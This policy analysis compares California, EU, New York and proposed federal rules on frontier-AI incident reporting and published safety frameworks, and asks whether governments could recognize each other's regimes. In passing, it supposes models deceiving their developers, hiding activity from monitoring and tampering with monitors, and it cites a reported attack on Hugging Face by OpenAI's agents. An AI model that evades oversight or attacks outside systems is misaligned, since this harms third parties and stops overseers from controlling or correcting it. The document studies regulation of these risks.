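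The developer must make its framework consistent with its choice of reporting rule before it switches rules. Suppose its framework commits it to reporting every critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days. If it then elects a federal standard and reports an incident only to the federal agency, it has met its reporting duty but broken its own framework, which California can penalize separately.

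A developer may also need its framework to decide whether an incident is reportable. Under the state laws, a model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Whether the risk has increased depends partly on how risky the model seemed before, which the developer assesses with the thresholds in its framework.

For example, a model might hide some of its activity from the developer's monitoring. If the last assessment found that the model was far from being able to carry out a major cyberattack, the developer could reasonably conclude that the deception added little risk. If the model had been close to that threshold, the same behaviour would be much more worrying. An official who hadn't read the framework would find it hard to judge either conclusion.

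But this problem affects only one of the four kinds of incident, since the other three depend on injury or other harm. The statute also defines catastrophic risk, so a developer can't narrow the definition in its framework. And because the framework is public, a federal agency with no framework rule of its own could read the one that California requires. Publication doesn't help much, though, if a developer wrongly decides that an incident isn't reportable, because it doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone.

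Incidents can also lead to changes in the framework. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists serious incidents and near misses, including those involving another company's similar model, among the grounds for reassessing a framework before its yearly review, if they suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, then make any necessary changes without undue delay. An incident is also a ground for updating the Model Report, the detailed safety report that the developer gives to the AI Office for each model.

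California links incident reporting to published safety frameworks more loosely. A framework must explain what will trigger an update, but the law doesn't require incidents to be one of the triggers.

Recognition doesn't remove the EU developer's duty to reassess, because the incident triggers that duty no matter where the developer sends the report. But if a developer has a serious incident, reports it only to another government and leaves its framework unchanged, the regulator responsible for the framework has no reason to ask why.

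The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives, would avoid this by letting the Under Secretary who receives incident reports also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. A government-licensed organization would then assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. This power would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

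### Can a regulator tell whether the developer followed its plan?

To prove after an incident that a developer broke its own framework, California's Attorney General has to know both what the developer promised and what it did.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to cut off a model's internet access within an hour of finding that the model has tampered with its monitoring, but then takes three days. It reports the incident only to a federal agency, under a standard that California has recognized. The federal agency may have no power to enforce the framework, and California, which does, may not know about the incident.

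If the federal form required the same four items as California's, the developer could complete it truthfully without mentioning the three-day delay, because none of the items concerns the developer's response. California would learn from a copy of the report that an incident had occurred, but it might need a whistleblower to learn how the developer had handled it.

An EU report would be much more useful because it covers the developer's response and, in its final version, any safeguards that failed. California could enforce its framework duty better with copies of EU incident reports than with the reports its own law requires. This is a good reason for the state to ask for those copies, even if it never recognizes EU reporting rules.

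If the recognizing government still requires developers to publish safety frameworks, it mainly lacks information about the incident. It needs that information to question a developer that leaves its framework unchanged after the incident, or to penalize one that violated its framework. A rule like New York's, which requires a copy of the incident report, would provide the basic facts.

A framework duty also covers events that fall outside incident reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger California's law. But a California framework must describe how the developer manages risks from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight. The state's framework rules therefore covered the subject, whether or not OpenAI broke its framework.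 A state that kept only incident reporting might have had no rule on it.

### Who gets to read the framework

The EU code requires a developer to give the AI Office access to its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. But according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. If all of its models count as at least as safe as an accepted reference model, it doesn't have to publish a summary.

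California requires almost the opposite:

| | California | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public can read | The framework, with any permitted redactions | A summary, if necessary |
| What the regulator receives | No separate unredacted copy | The whole framework, unredacted |
| Permitted removals | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything the law requires | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
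| Explanation of removals | Required, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Not required in the public summary |
| Review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner after events such as a serious incident |

A California developer must also keep the redacted material for five years. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed goes further by letting the developer's independent auditor read the unredacted framework.

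The contents differ as well. The EU code requires a developer to define tiers of systemic risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached. California doesn't require such forecasts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". California's legislature, by contrast, found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and largely made that practice compulsory.

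The difference in publication makes recognition harder for California than for the EU. If California accepted the EU's framework duty in place of its own, a developer could send its full framework to the AI Office and publish a five-page summary. Californians could no longer read the full framework, and state officials could read it only if the developer or the AI Office agreed to show it to them. California could fix this by requiring publication, but that would reinstate the duty it had waived.

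The EU would have an easier choice because its duty has two parts. It could accept a framework published under California law in place of the public summary, since the framework would normally contain more, while still requiring the unredacted version for the AI Office. Accepting the California framework for both purposes would be a mistake, because the AI Office would lose the redacted passages, risk tiers and forecasts. But a developer could supply these in a confidential annex, so that the AI Office has everything it has now.

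The FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches by having developers publish their frameworks with redactions and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If Congress passed it as written, federal officials would have much the same access as the AI Office, and the public would have more than the EU code gives it. That would make an agreement on frameworks more plausible, although the US and EU would still differ on what a framework must contain.

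### Recognizing frameworks and keeping incident reports local

A government could also do the reverse, accepting foreign frameworks while requiring its own incident reports. The Illinois bill SB 3444 included only the first half of this design. It would have accepted EU safety requirements but had no incident-reporting duty.

There is a reasonable case for the reverse design, in which a country recognizes foreign safety frameworks but requires incidents to be reported to it directly. A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon doesn't depend on which country the user is in, so it makes sense to assess that ability once. But an incident harms people in a particular place, and officials there may need to act quickly. Australia needed a prompt warning about the breach of its Medicare portal, not a separate Australian framework from OpenAI.

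The two designs benefit different groups:

| | Incident reports recognized, frameworks local | Frameworks recognized, incident reports local |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Avoid a short extra report, perhaps during an emergency | Avoid overlapping rules on risk management, and possibly overlapping penalties |
| Local emergency officials | Depend on a copy or on another agency | Hear directly from the developer |
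| Local public | Can still read the framework | May lose access to it |
| Local enforcement authority | Can still punish a broken framework, if it learns of the breach | May have to leave this to the other government |

A global developer would probably prefer that a state recognize foreign safety frameworks and keep its own incident reporting duty, because a framework governs the developer's work all year, while the developer may never have to file an incident report. The local public would be better off if the state recognized foreign incident reports and kept its own framework duty.

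The reverse design is easiest to defend between governments that both require publication. California and New York could recognize each other's frameworks without hiding anything from the public. But one document can already satisfy both states, so recognition would mainly reduce penalties, which neither state has an obvious reason to want. The developer that skipped its promised tests, for example, might owe $1 million instead of $2 million.

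If California recognized the EU's framework duty, developers would save more, but the public would also lose more. The state could limit that loss by recognizing the EU's risk assessment requirements while keeping its own publication rule. A developer would then write its framework to EU standards and publish it in California, which it can largely do already if the framework covers California's ten topics.

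### What developers, officials and researchers have proposed

The closest thing to a proposal for mutual recognition of frontier AI rules came from OpenAI. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they sign a parallel framework such as the EU code or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company's public post about the letter, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the federal government, as an example of such an agency.

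Recognition would have gone one way, because the letter didn't propose that the EU accept anything from California. It would have covered California's requirements as a whole. OpenAI argued that the EU code already created requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California", according to PYMNTS. That was a fair description of the general subject matter, since both regimes deal with risk assessment, security and incidents, and California had not yet settled its law.

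The proposal had a serious weakness, however, because it relied on a developer having signed the code. The code states in its objectives that even adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, yet California would have accepted a signature as enough. Californians could also have lost access to published frameworks, and the state might not have received reports of dangerous deception, because EU rules probably don't require them.

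In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning choosing the rules that suit a company best. The charge is plausible, since OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code and would have benefited at once. But the request could still be sensible, and the gaps between the two sets of rules are a better objection to it than OpenAI's motives.

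The law that California adopted in September 2025 requires both incident reporting and published safety frameworks. It has no route for compliance through EU rules and does not recognize frameworks published under other regimes. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Their sponsorship doesn't show whether they would object to separating the two duties, because the final bill allowed incident reporting to be recognized on its own.

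Newsom seems to have viewed the law partly as a substitute for federal action. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he stressed the need for state policy "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". This fits a clause that lets only federal rules replace the state's, but he didn't discuss whether foreign reports should count.

By 2026, OpenAI was emphasizing a national system. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that Congress could build on the similar laws states have already passed, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced models. After the Hugging Face attack, the company also asked California to strengthen its law. The two positions are compatible because stronger state rules could make a national system more demanding if Congress copied them. But if Congress replaced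 the state laws, recognition would have no state duties left to adjust.

Researchers have mostly compared the rules without proposing that governments recognize them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds more agreement among frontier AI regimes on how to govern AI than on which models and companies to cover. Differences in coverage are a problem for any kind of recognition, because a government can't rely on another regime for reports about a company that regime doesn't regulate.

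In a statement published with the final text, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter called the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards" and urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions. The code already allows developers to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, and California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use such standards. A good international standard on incident response could therefore shape what developers do under both regimes without either government recognizing the other's law.

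No government, developer or research group appears to have proposed that EU and US authorities recognize each other's incident reports and nothing else. Few companies would benefit, since the EU chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow its rules.
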